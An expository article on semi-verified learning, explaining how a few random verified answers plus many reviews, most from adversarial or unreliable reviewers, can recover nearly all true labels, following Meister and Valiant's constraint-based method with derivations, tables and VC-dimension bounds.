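# Recovering true labels when most reviewers are adversarial

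## The problem: finding true labels when most reviewers cannot be trusted

Crowdsourcing combines judgements from many people, most of them strangers to whoever runs the project, into one answer per question. Researchers and companies use it to label training data for machine learning, grade coursework in large online classes, and rate products and restaurants. The usual ways of combining the judgements work when most contributors are honest and fairly careful. Theoretical computer scientists have studied, mostly since 2014, how much one can still learn when the reliable contributors are a minority, possibly a small one, and nobody knows who they are. Often one can learn almost everything, as long as a trusted source can supply the correct answers to a handful of the questions.

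In *A Data Prism*, Meister and Valiant (2018) introduce the problem with a market survey. A company asks many customers for their opinions on two or three of its products each. Later it wants to know what full-time students think of every product. A small share of the customers were students, but the survey did not record which ones. The company can hire a few students and ask them about a small number of products picked at random. Meister and Valiant prove that these few opinions, combined with the old survey, are enough to work out what students think of nearly all the products, provided that each customer rated enough of them. The number of opinions the company has to buy does not grow with the number of products. The guarantee holds whatever the other customers wrote, even if a single malicious party wrote all their answers to hide the students' views.

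### The task and its notation

There are n *items*, each with an unknown true label that is either true or false. In the survey, an item is a product, and its label is whether students like it. Each of m *reviewers* reports a label for r items chosen at random. A share α of the reviewers is *good*, meaning that each of a good reviewer's reports is wrong with probability at most p, independently of the others, where p is below one half. In the survey, p measures how often an individual student's opinion differs from the prevailing student opinion. The share α may be far below one half.

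The algorithm is given all the reports, but no indication of which reviewers are good. It is also given k *verified answers*, which are the true labels of k randomly chosen items. It must label all n items so that, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most a fraction ε of the labels are wrong. The interesting case is where k depends on α, ε and δ but not on n.

Neither tolerance can go to zero while k stays fixed. δ must be positive because a random sample of items can be unrepresentative. ε must be positive because Meister and Valiant describe a case in which the reviews establish only that at most r − 1 items are false. Finding any false items would then take a number of verified answers proportional to n.

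The remaining (1 − α)m reviewers are called *bad*, but the model assumes nothing about them. Some may be careless, some may sincerely hold different opinions, like the customers who are not students, and some may lie. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) allows the liars to collude, to know how the reliable reviewers behave, and to adapt their answers to reports that others have already submitted. They cannot adapt their answers to the trusted judgements, because the experimenter makes those after all the reviews are in. For example, students who grade each other's work may agree to inflate the marks, and firms plant good reviews of their own products and bad reviews of their rivals'.

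Bad majorities can also occur in practice. Willard-Grace, Klima and colleagues (2026), in *Using Epidemiological Test Diagnostics to Select Fraud Detection Methods*, ran an online survey of people in California who care for children with chronic conditions, offering a $30 gift card for each completed response. They received 646 valid records and 905 fraudulent ones, which they traced to automated software. Pooling the two would have raised the share of respondents reporting at least one hospitalisation in the past year from 27 to 43 percent. In 13 other studies of survey fraud they reviewed, the fraudulent share ranged from 13 to 97 percent and exceeded half in eight. The review was not exhaustive, and researchers who write about fraud have presumably encountered a good deal of it, but these cases show that one cannot assume an honest majority without checking.

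### Why majority vote fails

The simplest way to combine reviews is to give each item the label that most of its reviewers reported. Suppose that α = 0.4, that good reviewers never err, and that bad reviewers always report the opposite of the truth. Each report is then right with probability 0.4. Collecting more reviews, the usual remedy for noisy votes, makes the majority less accurate here. It is right about 32 percent of the time with five reports on an item, and about 2 percent of the time with 101.

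The trouble can begin even before good reviewers become a minority. If they err with probability p and everybody else lies, correct reports make up a share α(1 − p) of the total, and voting breaks down once that product falls below one half. With p = 0.1 this happens at α = 0.55. At the other end, when only a small fraction of the reviewers is reliable, Awasthi, Blum and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient PAC Learning from the Crowd*, regard the failure of voting as inevitable. Nor does it take malice. Zeng and Shen (2021), in *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd*, cite an experiment that asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. More than 60 percent said yes, and said so with high confidence. (The capital is Harrisburg.)

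Reversing the majority vote does not reliably recover the true labels, even when liars are known to be in the majority. Bad reviewers can tell the truth about half of the items and lie about the other half, which makes the reversed vote as wrong as the original. Trusting reviewers who agree with each other can also fail, because it favors liars who coordinate. Agreement is also hard to measure when each reviewer scores only a few of many items because, as Steinhardt and colleagues note, two reviewers will almost certainly have no item in common.

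### Why the reviews alone cannot settle the answer

When fewer than half of the reviewers can be trusted, no rule that looks only at the reviews can succeed in general, however clever it is. Suppose that half of the customers in the survey are students and half are retirees. Everyone within a group has the same opinions, but the two groups like different products. One analyst wants to know what students think, another wants to know what retirees think, and both have the same file of responses. A method that uses only that file gives both analysts the same output, so it fails at least one of them.

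Suppose two labellings of the n items, A and B, differ on more than 2εn items. Half the reviewers report A and the other half report B, all with the usual error rate of good reviewers. The reviews would look exactly the same whether A is the truth and the first half are good, or B is the truth and the second half are good. Since A and B differ on more than 2εn items, no answer can be within εn errors of both. Any method that succeeds in one case therefore fails in the other, and neither more computing power nor more reviewers will change that.

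Adversaries can create this situation on purpose. In the construction of Steinhardt and colleagues, the dishonest reviewers behave exactly as reliable ones would, except that they first shuffle the items by a random permutation. The shuffle doesn't change anything that could expose them, such as how often they answer "true", how closely they agree with each other, or how many mistakes they make. A smaller α lets the adversaries form more groups of this kind. With α = 1/10, they can split into nine groups, each as large as the good group and each with its own made-up labels. Ten explanations then fit the reviews equally well, and no method can be guaranteed to pick the right one more than one time in ten.

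The same obstacle arises outside crowdsourcing. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, consider estimating an average when half of the data are real and the other half are a copy shifted by some large amount. Nothing in the data shows which half is real. But they suggest that such symmetries may be the only real difficulty. If so, one could hope to narrow the possibilities down to two, or to a number not much larger than 1/α. Learning that returns a short list of candidate answers, at least one of them accurate, is called *list-decodable learning*.

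### Breaking the tie by assumption

Most methods for combining labels return a single answer because they rule out the rival explanations by assumption. Many build on a model that Dawid and Skene proposed in 1979. It assumes that each reviewer has a fixed probability of error that depends on the true label but not on the particular item, and that reviewers err independently of one another. In a simpler version, the one-coin model, each reviewer has the same error rate whatever the true label. An analyst can then estimate the error rates from how often pairs of reviewers agree, and give more weight to the votes of accurate reviewers.

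Even within this model, two opposite explanations can fit the reviews equally well. Kleindessner and Awasthi (2018) give the simplest example in *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries*. If all the reviewers always agree, then either all of them are always right or all of them are always wrong. Analysts rule out the second possibility by assuming that reviewers do better, on average, than random guessing. Simple methods do well when this assumption holds. In *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift*, Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues (2026) prove that if all reviewers share one error rate below one half, and neither label is too rare, majority vote matches the best possible method on every item. They state that this result applies to non-adversarial reviewers.

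Some work in this tradition allows a limited number of adversaries. The algorithm of Kleindessner and Awasthi tolerates reviewers who collude perfectly and whose errors follow any pattern, but it needs at least m/2 + 2 of the m reviewers to obey the one-coin model with error rates below one half. Ma and Olshevsky (2020), in *Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion*, likewise assume that the majority of reviewers follow that model. One half is a natural limit for such methods. Kleindessner and Awasthi show that when exactly half of the reviewers obey the model, two solutions with the accurate and inaccurate reviewers swapped can fit the same rates of agreement, as in the example of the students and the retirees.

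These assumptions are useless for the survey, because students are a minority of customers and nobody knows how the other customers' opinions are distributed. The methods that follow therefore assume neither an honest majority nor any model of the bad reviewers. They still assume that good reviewers' errors are independent and occur with probability at most p. This is a restriction, because if students split 60 to 40 on many products, p is 0.4 and good reviewers provide much less information than they would at p = 0.

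### Breaking the tie with verified answers

*Semi-verified learning* is learning from a large, mostly untrusted dataset and a very small trusted one. The trusted data replaces the assumption that most reviewers are honest. Meister and Valiant give the smallest example. Suppose that all n items are true, but the reviews establish only that the two labels in each pair of items are equal. The reviews then fit two labellings, one with every item true and one with every item false. Verifying a single item therefore determines the labels of the other n − 1.

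The case of the ten groups requires few additional verified answers. Suppose that each of the nine invented labellings differs from the truth on half of the items. A randomly chosen verified answer then contradicts a given invented labelling with probability 1/2. The probability that the labelling agrees with all of ten such answers is 1/1024, and the probability that any of the nine does is below 1 percent. In the related problem of learning a general rule for labelling, Awasthi and colleagues find that one answer from an expert is enough when 40 percent of the reviewers are perfect.

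The verified answers are used to test whole labellings, whereas the common practice is to plant questions with known answers and grade each reviewer on them. With n = 10,000 items, k = 50 verified answers and r = 4 items per reviewer, only about 2 percent of reviewers will have scored a verified item, and one item is weak evidence about a reviewer. The labellings themselves have to come from the reviews, and the difficult part is extracting a short list of them when bad reviewers wrote most of the reviews.

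Sometimes the reviews cannot determine the true labels. Suppose each reviewer scores a single item, exactly half of the reviewers are good and never err, and the bad half always report the opposite of the truth. Every item then receives equally many "true" and "false" reviews, whatever its label. All 2ⁿ labellings fit the reviews equally well, and k verified answers reveal only those k labels. A reviewer who scores several items also provides evidence about how the labels of those items are related, so r, the number of items each reviewer scores, matters as much as α, the fraction of reviewers who are good.

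### Origins

*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014), an early precursor, describes a protocol that lets honest users of an online community do nearly as well as if they had excluded all the dishonest ones from the start, even when manipulators who coordinate form a large majority. Users learn after each interaction how well it went for them, so feedback keeps arriving. Steinhardt and colleagues, who call Christiano's work the closest to their own, instead used a single batch of ratings and a small number of judgements by the experimenter. Their method clusters the reviewers to pick out the best items when there are about as many reviewers as items. Charikar and colleagues then extended the approach from ratings to statistical estimation in general and introduced the semi-verified model by name. They took the list-decodable model from 2008 work by Balcan and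 others.

In *A Data Prism*, an August 2017 preprint, Meister and Valiant returned to reviewers and items, but asked how small α can be if each reviewer scores only r items. They let the reviewers vastly outnumber the items and replaced the geometric methods of the earlier papers with a combinatorial one. The version they published at the Conference on Learning Theory in July 2018 restates several bounds in terms of α instead of r, and it takes precedence where the two differ. When good reviewers make no mistakes and everyone scores four items, any share of good reviewers above one in sixteen is enough.

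## How many items each reviewer must score

The figure of one in sixteen comes from the 16 possible combinations of four true/false labels. If every reviewer answered by tossing coins, each combination would make up about one sixteenth of the reviews. Good reviewers who never err all report the true combination, so once they are more than one sixteenth of all reviewers, it appears more often than it would by coin tossing. The bad reviewers cannot remove this excess, because they control only their own answers. Meister and Valiant prove that this small excess is enough to recover nearly all the labels, and observe that without it the reviews can be worthless.

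When good reviewers make mistakes, the condition becomes

α > 1/(2 − 2p)ʳ,

which is the same as r > log(1/α) / log(2 − 2p).

### Deriving the condition

Take any set of r items and consider the reviewers who scored exactly those items. Each of them reports one of 2ʳ possible *patterns*, where a pattern is one combination of r labels. The experimenter assigns items at random, so if enough reviewers score the set, the share of good ones among them is close to α. (If reviewers picked their own items, bad reviewers could crowd onto certain sets and outnumber the good ones there by more than usual.)

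Because a good reviewer's errors are independent, the reviewer labels all r items correctly with probability at least (1 − p)ʳ. The true pattern therefore makes up at least α(1 − p)ʳ of the reviews of the set. Bad reviewers can raise this share by telling the truth, but they cannot lower it.

If the answers were spread evenly over the patterns, each would have a share of 1/2ʳ. The condition requires the true pattern to have more than that:

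α(1 − p)ʳ > 1/2ʳ.

Dividing both sides by (1 − p)ʳ gives α > 1/(2 − 2p)ʳ.

Each additional item multiplies the true pattern's guaranteed share, relative to an even share, by 2 − 2p, which is twice a good reviewer's accuracy. This multiplier is 2 if good reviewers never err and 1 if they guess (p = 1/2), in which case no number of items helps. With α = 0.05 and p = 0.1, the true pattern is guaranteed only 0.09 times an even share when reviewers score one item. This rises to 0.16 times with two items, 0.94 with five and 1.70 with six, so six items are enough.

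### Turning reviews into constraints

Meister and Valiant convert the reviews into constraints on the labels. For each set of r items, they allow every pattern that makes up more than 1/2ʳ of the reviews of that set and forbid the rest. When the condition holds, the true pattern is always allowed, whatever the bad reviewers do. The rule also forbids at least one pattern in every set, because all 2ʳ patterns cannot each make up more than 1/2ʳ of the reviews.

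Suppose that α = 0.3, that good reviewers never err, and that everyone scores two items as true (T) or false (F). There are four possible patterns (TT, TF, FT and FF), so the cut-off is 25 percent. If both items are true, the good reviewers all report TT, which gives that pattern 30 percent of the reports. The bad reviewers can distribute the other 70 percent as they like.

| What the bad reviewers do | TT | TF | FT | FF | Forbidden patterns |
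|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread their answers evenly over the false patterns | 30% | 23.3% | 23.3% | 23.3% | TF, FT, FF |
| Always report the opposite of the truth | 30% | 0% | 0% | 70% | TF, FT |
| Balance the votes on each item | 30% | 20% | 20% | 30% | TF, FT |
| Keep as many false patterns allowed as possible | 30% | 26% | 26% | 18% | FF |

Spreading the answers evenly is the worst choice for the bad reviewers, because it leaves the truth as the only allowed pattern. Balancing the votes, so that half of the reviewers call the first item true and half call the second item true, hides the truth on each item separately, but the fact that the two labels are equal can still be inferred from the pair. The bad reviewers leave the most possibilities open by keeping two false patterns above 25 percent. Keeping all three above it would take more than 75 percent of the reviews, and they write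 only 70 percent. They always have to give up at least one false pattern, but they can choose a different one for each pair of items.

The cut-off depends only on r, so an analyst can apply the rule without knowing α or p exactly, as long as the condition holds. An analyst who knows both can use the higher cut-off α(1 − p)ʳ and sometimes rule out more patterns. With α = 0.4, p = 0 and two items, the bad reviewers can keep three patterns above 25 percent, but at most two can reach the higher cut-off of 40 percent.

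Finding labels that respect a list of allowed patterns on small sets of items is a *constraint satisfaction problem*. Here the true labelling respects every constraint, and theorists call such a solution a *planted assignment*. Meister and Valiant assume only that every set of r items has at least one forbidden pattern and that the planted assignment respects all the constraints. They prove that a number of verified answers that does not depend on n is then enough to recover all but εn of the labels.

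Forbidding one pattern per set rules out almost all labellings because there are so many sets. A hundred items have about 10³⁰ possible labellings. If every set of four items has a forbidden pattern, at most 166,751 labellings avoid all the forbidden patterns, by the Sauer–Shelah lemma, a standard result in combinatorics. The number reaches this maximum when FFFF is forbidden in every set, which leaves exactly the labellings with at most three false items. Any two of those labellings differ on at most six of the hundred items.

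### Why the condition cannot be weakened

If α ≤ 1/(2 − 2p)ʳ, the bad reviewers can make all 2ʳ patterns equally common on every set of items. For example, when α = 1/4, p = 0 and r = 2, the good reviewers give the true pattern 25 percent of the reviews, and the bad reviewers can give 25 percent to each of the other three. An analyst sees the same four shares whether the true pattern is TT, TF, FT or FF.

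Meister and Valiant state the general result without proof, but the argument is short. Suppose that each good reviewer errs on each item with probability exactly p. Good reviewers then contribute a share αpʲ(1 − p)ʳ⁻ʲ of all reviews to each pattern with j mistakes. Because p is below one half, this share is largest when j = 0, and at α = 1/(2 − 2p)ʳ it is then exactly 1/2ʳ, an even share among the 2ʳ patterns. The good reviewers therefore don't push any pattern above an even share, and the bad reviewers can fill each pattern up to that level. They have exactly enough reviews to do so, because the even shares add up to 1 and the good reviewers supply α, leaving the 1 − α that the bad reviewers write. A smaller α leaves larger gaps, but also more bad reviews to fill them.

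With p = 0.1 and two items, the critical value of α is 1/1.8², or about 30.9 percent. At that value, the reviews of a pair of true items divide as follows.

| Pattern | From good reviewers | From bad reviewers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| TT | 25.0% | 0% | 25% |
| TF | 2.8% | 22.2% | 25% |
| FT | 2.8% | 22.2% | 25% |
| FF | 0.3% | 24.7% | 25% |

So in the earlier example with α = 0.3, an error rate of 10 percent is enough to let bad reviewers hide the true pattern completely, because good reviewers would report it in only 24.3 percent of the reviews.

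The bad reviewers do not have to collude for this to work. Each needs to know only the true labels of their own r items and the error rate of good reviewers, and can then pick a pattern at random in the right proportions. If each reviewer is independently good with probability α, every review is equally likely to be any of the 2ʳ patterns, whichever of the 2ⁿ labellings is true. More reviews therefore add no information, and the analyst learns only the k verified labels, as in the earlier case of one item per reviewer.

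This is a worst case, and bad reviewers who are merely careless or hold different opinions will rarely produce such an exact balance. But an analyst still cannot safely apply the rule below the threshold. For example, if α = 0.2 and all the other reviewers report FF on a pair of true items, only 20 percent of the reports are TT, and the rule excludes the correct labels.

### The effect of errors on r

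The table gives the smallest r that satisfies the condition when 5 percent of reviewers are good.

| Error rate p of good reviewers | Smallest r | Guaranteed share of the true pattern | Even share, 1/2ʳ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5% | 3.1% |
| 0.1 | 6 | 2.7% | 1.6% |
| 0.25 | 8 | 0.50% | 0.39% |
| 0.4 | 17 | 0.00085% | 0.00076% |

Small error rates add little to the number of items each reviewer must score, but that number grows quickly as p approaches one half. At p = 0.49, each reviewer would have to score 152 items. If students split 60 to 40, so that p = 0.4, each customer would have to rate 17 products, and the true pattern would make up about one review in 118,000, compared with one in 131,072 if all patterns were equally common. Detecting such a small difference takes an enormous number of reviews of the same 17 products.

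A smaller share of good reviewers is much easier to compensate for. Halving α requires one more item per reviewer if good reviewers never err, and about four more at p = 0.4. In an example from Meister and Valiant's 2017 preprint, reviewers score ten items each, and good reviewers who make no mistakes can be as rare as just over 1 in 1,024. With the same ten items, the share of good reviewers has to exceed 1 in 357 at p = 0.1, and about 1 in 6 at p = 0.4. Methods that look for a few underlying types of reviewer, as many recommendation systems do, probably could not handle a share below 1/r, which is one in ten here.

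The rule also works when reviewers score more items than necessary. An analyst can treat a review of ten items as a review of each of the 252 five-item sets it contains, and apply the rule to those sets.

### What independent errors contribute

The factor (1 − p)ʳ in the derivation is correct only if a good reviewer's mistakes are independent of one another. Without independence, an error rate of p guarantees only that a reviewer gets all r items right with probability at least 1 − rp, which guarantees nothing once rp reaches 1. Dependence between mistakes can help or do great harm. A reviewer who gets everything wrong on one form in ten, and makes no mistakes on the others, has an error rate of 0.1 but reports the true pattern 90 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for independent errors on six items. A reviewer who makes exactly one mistake in every set of four items has an error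 rate of 0.25 and never reports the true pattern.

Without the assumption, (1 − p)ʳ in the derivation becomes 1 − rp. At p = 0.1, six items are still enough when 5 percent of reviewers are good. But at p = 0.25, no number of items guarantees that the true pattern will pass the cut-off unless more than half of the reviewers are good.

Good reviewers may also make the same mistakes as one another. The theorem allows the error rate to vary between items as long as it never exceeds p, so differences in difficulty alone don't violate its assumptions. But p then has to describe the hardest items, where the error rate can be much higher than average. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) analysed 500 items on which four annotators had judged whether one sentence follows from another. Annotators' odds of departing from the consensus were about nine times higher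 on ambiguous items, which corresponds to an error rate of roughly 35 percent on those items and 6 percent on the rest. They inferred which items were ambiguous from the annotations themselves, which probably exaggerates the contrast. If true/false items had these error rates and 5 percent of reviewers were good, five items per reviewer would be enough when p is 6 percent, but 12 would be necessary when p is 35 percent.

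Suppose that good reviewers err on item i with probability pᵢ. The true pattern then passes the cut-off if α, multiplied by 2(1 − pᵢ) for each of the r items, is greater than 1. An item that good reviewers get wrong more than half the time lowers this product, but easier items in the set can make up for it. With α = 0.05, seven items at an error rate of 10 percent and one at 70 percent give a product of about 1.8, so the true pattern still passes. But if every good reviewer is wrong about an item, the product is zero, and the bad reviewers can get the true pattern forbidden in every set that contains that item.

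Reviewers can share mistakes without ever communicating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) lists common causes that correlate the errors of people who vote in secret, such as the same evidence, the same concepts and methods, or the same noisy room. Large language models, which developers now often use to review other models' answers, also share errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested three leading models from different companies on picking the better of two responses. Each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The correlation between their errors was 0.56. At that accuracy, when one model is wrong about an item, another is wrong about it roughly 60 percent of the time. Good reviewers with an average error rate of 8 percent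 can therefore still be mostly wrong on some items.

Choosing only the most accurate reviewers may make this worse. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, against 33 percent for random choice, and more accurate models did so more often. A mixture of reviewers may share fewer mistakes. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.07 between the errors of a leading model and those of a smaller, openly available one. But the smaller models were much less accurate, so adding them to the good reviewers would raise p.

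Meister and Valiant define good reviewers as ones who err independently and have an error rate below one half on every item. Real reviewers may seldom meet both requirements, because of a tension between competence and independence that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. Judges plausibly err independently on a single question with all its evidence fixed, but on some questions the evidence is misleading and most judges will be wrong. Over a wide range of questions, judges are plausibly right most of the time, but their errors are correlated.

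*A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) shows that as a jury grows, the probability of a correct majority verdict approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading, which is usually below 1. Adding jurors reduces errors in interpreting the evidence but does not make the evidence more reliable.

Misleading evidence limits the recovery of labels in a similar way. Suppose it leads good reviewers to agree on the wrong label for a fraction q of the items, and they report this label as reliably as they report the right one elsewhere. The constraints then protect the labelling that the evidence supports, which differs from the truth on qn items. If none of the k verified answers concerns a misleading item, the algorithm receives the same data as if that labelling were true. Its guarantee then applies to that labelling, so up to a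 fraction ε + q of the returned labels may be wrong. With k = 50 and q = 0.001, the verified answers include no misleading items about 95 percent of the time. With q = 0.05, at least one verified answer contradicts the good reviewers' consensus 92 percent of the time, in which case Meister and Valiant's guarantee no longer applies.

The student survey largely avoids this problem because its labels are the students' own prevailing opinions. If an advertisement persuades most students to like a poor product, the correct label is that students like it.

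## What a few random verified answers can certify

The constraints rule out most labellings but usually leave more than one, and the reviews cannot determine which of those is true. Choosing between them requires the verified answers. The simplest way to use these is to test one complete guess, which takes a small number of answers that does not depend on n.

### Testing one guess

Suppose an analyst has guessed all n labels and compares the guess with the true labels of s randomly chosen items. (A method may run several such tests, so s can be smaller than k, the total number of verified answers.) If more than a fraction ε of the guess is wrong, each check passes with probability below 1 − ε, and all s checks pass with probability below

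(1 − ε)ˢ ≤ e^(−εs).

The right-hand side falls to δ when s = ln(1/δ)/ε. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, this gives 93 checks. Using (1 − ε)ˢ directly gives 90, since 0.95⁹⁰ is just under 0.01. Those 90 checks are enough for ten thousand items or ten million, because the calculation depends on the share of wrong labels, not the number of items.

Raising confidence takes fewer additional checks than raising accuracy. Lowering δ from 1 percent to 0.1 percent takes 45 more checks, while lowering ε from 5 percent to 1 percent takes 369 more.

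Here δ is the probability that a bad guess passes, not the probability that a guess that passes is bad. An analyst who tests a thousand guesses, each with slightly more than 5 percent of its labels wrong, can expect about ten to pass, and every guess that passes will be bad.

The test also often rejects good guesses. A guess with 1 percent of its labels wrong is well within the 5 percent tolerance, but it passes all 90 checks only 40 percent of the time. An analyst can instead make 165 checks and allow up to two mistakes. A guess that is more than 5 percent wrong still passes less than 1 percent of the time, but one that is 1 percent wrong passes 77 percent of the time.

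### How the test can fail

The calculation assumes that every item is equally likely to be checked. Suppose a company has guessed what students think of 10,000 products and is wrong about the 1,000 that sell least. If it verifies only bestsellers, all 90 checks pass even though 10 percent of its guesses are wrong.

Customers on crowdsourcing platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk often mix "golden questions", whose answers they already know, into their tasks. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) cites earlier research showing that this practice is vulnerable to collusion among annotators. Workers who find out which questions are golden can answer those carefully and the rest carelessly.

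The analyst can check some items with higher probability than others, as long as the probabilities are known and none is zero. In *Probably Approximately Correct Labels*, Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic (2025) correct for the unequal probabilities by dividing each error they find by the probability of checking that item.

The guess must also be fixed before the draw. An analyst who sees the 90 verified answers first can copy them into a guess that passes every check even though the other 99.1 percent of its 10,000 labels are wrong. Bad reviewers can produce the same result without the analyst's help if they learn in advance which items the trusted source will verify, because they can all support one false labelling that matches the truth only on those items. The verified items should therefore be drawn after the reviews are in, or at least kept secret until then.

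After a guess fails, the next one needs fresh checks. Suppose 30 percent of a guess is wrong, so that about 27 of the 90 checks fail. If the analyst corrects those 27 labels and reruns the same 90 checks, the new guess passes them all, but 29.7 percent of it is still wrong. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes the same danger in machine learning, where developers who keep adjusting a model to the same held-out test data end up fitting the model to that data. The paper also gives a method for safely testing many guesses on one held-out set.

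The risk of accepting a bad guess grows with the number of guesses tested, even if each is checked on new items. If an analyst tests ten bad guesses on 90 new items each, the probability that at least one passes can reach about 9.5 percent. Checking 135 new items per guess brings that probability back below 1 percent.

Finally, the verified answers have to be true. If a single hired student in the student survey disagrees with the prevailing student opinion 10 percent of the time, a perfect guess has less than a one in ten thousand chance of matching all 90 individual opinions. Asking nine students about each product and taking the majority makes all 90 answers correct about 92 percent of the time, but requires 810 opinions.

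### Choosing from a list

One set of checks can test many guesses at once, provided that the analyst wrote all of them down before the draw. Suppose the list contains N labellings, one of which is the truth. Each bad labelling on it passes s checks with probability at most (1 − ε)ˢ. The probability that any of them passes is at most the sum of these probabilities, N(1 − ε)ˢ, a step that mathematicians call the union bound. This is below δ when

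s ≥ (ln N + ln(1/δ))/ε.

The analyst can then return any labelling that passes every check. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, a list of a thousand candidates takes 225 checks and a list of a million takes 360. The number of checks grows only with the logarithm of N, so even very long lists are practical.

A list of all 2ⁿ labellings is still too long. The natural logarithm of 2ⁿ is about 0.69n, so the formula requires more checks than there are items. The forbidden patterns shorten the list enough to make the method useful. When every set of four items has a forbidden pattern, the Sauer–Shelah lemma limits the number of remaining labellings to about n³/6. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the formula then requires the following numbers of checks.

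| Items | Labellings left, at most | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 thousand | 1.7 × 10¹¹ | 594 |
| 1 million | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 863 |
| 1 billion | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | 1,267 |

The number of checks still grows with n, though slowly. However, many of these labellings are nearly identical, and an analyst who tolerates some errors need not tell them apart.

### Why a fixed number of checks is enough

Meister and Valiant remove the dependence on n by grouping similar labellings. Their argument uses the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, a standard measure of how varied a collection of labellings is. A collection *shatters* a set of items if every pattern of labels on those items appears in at least one of its labellings. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters.

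Every set of r items has a forbidden pattern, so the labellings that satisfy the constraints cannot shatter any set of r items. Their VC dimension is therefore at most r − 1. (Meister and Valiant use the slightly looser bound r, which makes no difference to the form of the result.)

A theorem that David Haussler published in 1995 shows that such a collection has a short list of representatives. If the VC dimension is d, then for any γ one can choose at most

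e(d + 1)(2e/γ)ᵈ

labellings so that every labelling in the collection differs from at least one of them on at most γn items. Here e is the constant 2.718. For r = 4 and γ = 0.05, this gives about 14 million representatives, whatever the value of n.

Haussler's proof is elaborate, but *On weak ε-nets and the Radon number* (2017) includes a short proof of a weaker bound that is also independent of n:

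1. Choose as many labellings from the collection as possible such that every two of them differ on more than γn items. Call their number M. Every other labelling in the collection is within γn items of one of these, since otherwise it could be added.
2. Draw t = 2 ln(M)/γ items at random. Two of the chosen labellings agree on all t items with probability at most (1 − γ)ᵗ, which is at most 1/M².
3. There are fewer than M²/2 pairs, so the probability that any pair agrees on the whole sample is below one half. Some sample of t items must therefore distinguish all M labellings.
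4. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, a collection of VC dimension d shows at most (et/d)ᵈ different patterns on t items. M can therefore be at most (et/d)ᵈ.

Since t is proportional to ln M, the last step bounds M by a power of ln M. Only a limited range of M satisfies this bound, and that range does not depend on n.

To recover the labels, Meister and Valiant take the representatives for γ = ε/2. The true labelling satisfies the constraints, so at least one representative is wrong on at most a fraction ε/2 of the items. They compare all the representatives with the k verified answers and return the one with the fewest disagreements. With enough answers, the good representative almost certainly disagrees with fewer than a fraction 2ε/3 of them. A representative that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of the items almost certainly disagrees with more than that. The union bound over the list then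 gives

k = O((r log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε),

where O(·) hides a constant factor.

An analyst can skip the representatives and return any labelling that satisfies the constraints and matches every verified answer. *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1989) gives a bound of the same form for this simpler method, with explicit constants. For r = 4, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the bound is 3,851 verified answers.

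This is more than the table gives even for a billion items. With these settings, the bound that doesn't depend on n is smaller only when n exceeds about 10²⁸. Its independence from n is therefore mainly of theoretical interest here, and the cruder count of labellings gives a better bound in practice.

*The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (Hanneke, 2015) improves the bound by removing the factor log(1/ε). Its method fits many labellings to overlapping parts of the verified data and takes a majority vote among them for each item. Applied to the labellings that satisfy the constraints, this gives k = O((r + log(1/δ))/ε). The majority vote may itself violate some constraints, but methods that must return a labelling from the original collection cannot avoid the factor log(1/ε) in general, according to the survey of known results in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic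 PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026).

All of these methods are slow. With 10,000 items there are about 416 trillion sets of four, each with its own constraint. Meister and Valiant estimate the running time of this approach as at least nʳ. One way to build the list is to add the items one at a time, keeping every labelling of the items so far that violates no constraint. The Sauer–Shelah lemma limits the list's growth, but the list can still reach the sizes in the table. Meister and Valiant instead develop a linear-time algorithm, but the number of verified answers it needs grows exponentially with r.

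### Many clusters or one

The labellings that satisfy the constraints fall into clusters whose members differ on few items. Haussler's theorem implies that the number of clusters needed does not depend on n. The verified answers only have to identify the right cluster, and how hard that is depends mainly on how much the clusters differ.

A single check tells apart the two opposite clusters described earlier, "all true" and "all false", which are the easiest case. When two candidates differ on a fraction q of the items, a random check separates them with probability q, so telling them apart takes about ln(1/δ)/q checks. A pair that differs on slightly more than 5 percent of the items takes about 90 checks, while a pair that differs on half takes seven.

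There can be many more than two clusters. Suppose that each reviewer scores two items, that the items are arranged in a line, and that the reviews rule out only labellings in which an earlier item is false and a later one is true. The remaining labellings are those in which the items are true up to some point and false after it. With ε = 0.05, we can choose 21 of these labellings so that any two differ on at least 5 percent of the items.

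For larger r, one can divide the items into r − 1 such lines, so that any r items include two from the same line and therefore still have a forbidden pattern. With r = 4, this gives at least 343 labellings, any two of which differ on at least 5 percent of the items. Meister and Valiant leave open how fast the number of clusters can grow as ε shrinks. This construction shows that for a fixed r the number can grow in proportion to (1/ε)ʳ⁻¹, matching the power of 1/ε in Haussler's upper bound.

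At the other extreme, there may be a single cluster whose members no small sample can distinguish. This happens in the earlier case, where the analyst can infer from the reviews only that at most r − 1 items are false. With 10,000 items and r = 4, the guess "all true" is then wrong on at most 0.03 percent of items, and the analyst knows this without checking any.

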